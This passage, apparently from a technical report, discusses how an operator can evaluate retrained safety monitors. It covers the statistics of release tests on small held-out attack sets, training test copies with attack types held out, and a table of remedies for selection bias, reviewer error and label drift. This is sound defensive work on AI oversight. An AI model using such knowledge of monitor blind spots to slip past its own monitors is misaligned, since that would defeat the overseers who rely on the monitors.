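Small test sets make it difficult to decide whether to release a retrained monitor. Suppose the old monitor catches 40 of 50 held-out attacks, and the operator releases the new one only if it catches at least 40. If the new monitor's true recall has fallen from 80% to 70%, it has about an 8% chance of passing. If its true recall is unchanged at 80%, it has about a 42% chance of failing. Allowing a small drop would block fewer good updates but let through more bad ones. Fifty variations on one attack also provide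 less evidence than 50 different attacks.

Holding some types of attack out of training deprives the live monitor of useful examples. To avoid this, the operator can train a test copy without one type, repeat this for other types, and then train the released monitor on everything. This tests how well the training method handles unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't test the monitor that goes live, so the operator would still need fresh attacks for a final check. The operator also can't keep reusing the same held-out types, because once it has changed a monitor to pass a test, the attacks in that test are no longer new.

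### What each remedy leaves untouched

The remedies deal with selection, reviewer error and label drift to different degrees:

| Remedy | Selection | Reviewer error | Label drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory reviews | Reduces it where cases have a real chance of review | Untouched | Untouched |
| Fuller review records | Makes later correction possible | Reduces errors from forced verdicts | Shows which standard applied |
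| Leaving unreviewed cases unlabelled | Prevents false "benign" labels but finds no harm | Untouched | Untouched |
| Better evidence | Untouched | Reduces it if reviewers use the evidence | Untouched |
| Weighted random audits | Corrects it on average | Reduces it if careful auditors recheck dismissed alerts | Untouched unless auditors relabel old cases |
| Examples made on purpose | Avoids it for harms that somebody can imagine | Avoids it for those examples | Avoids it only while the definition of harm stays the same |
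| Separate novelty detector | Reduces it for harm that looks unusual | Untouched once people review the alerts | Untouched |
| Frozen earlier monitor | Recovers some cases that updates dropped | Untouched | Untouched |
| Release test on held-out types | Detects some losses | Detects some losses | Untouched unless the operator updates the test labels |

Random audits by careful reviewers and a release test on held-out attack types are a good combination for an operator who can make only a few changes, because the audits can find harm that nobody thought to test for and the test can include attacks too rare for an audit to find. Neither corrects old labels made under a different standard. To correct those, the operator has to keep the original evidence and have people relabel old cases by the current standard.
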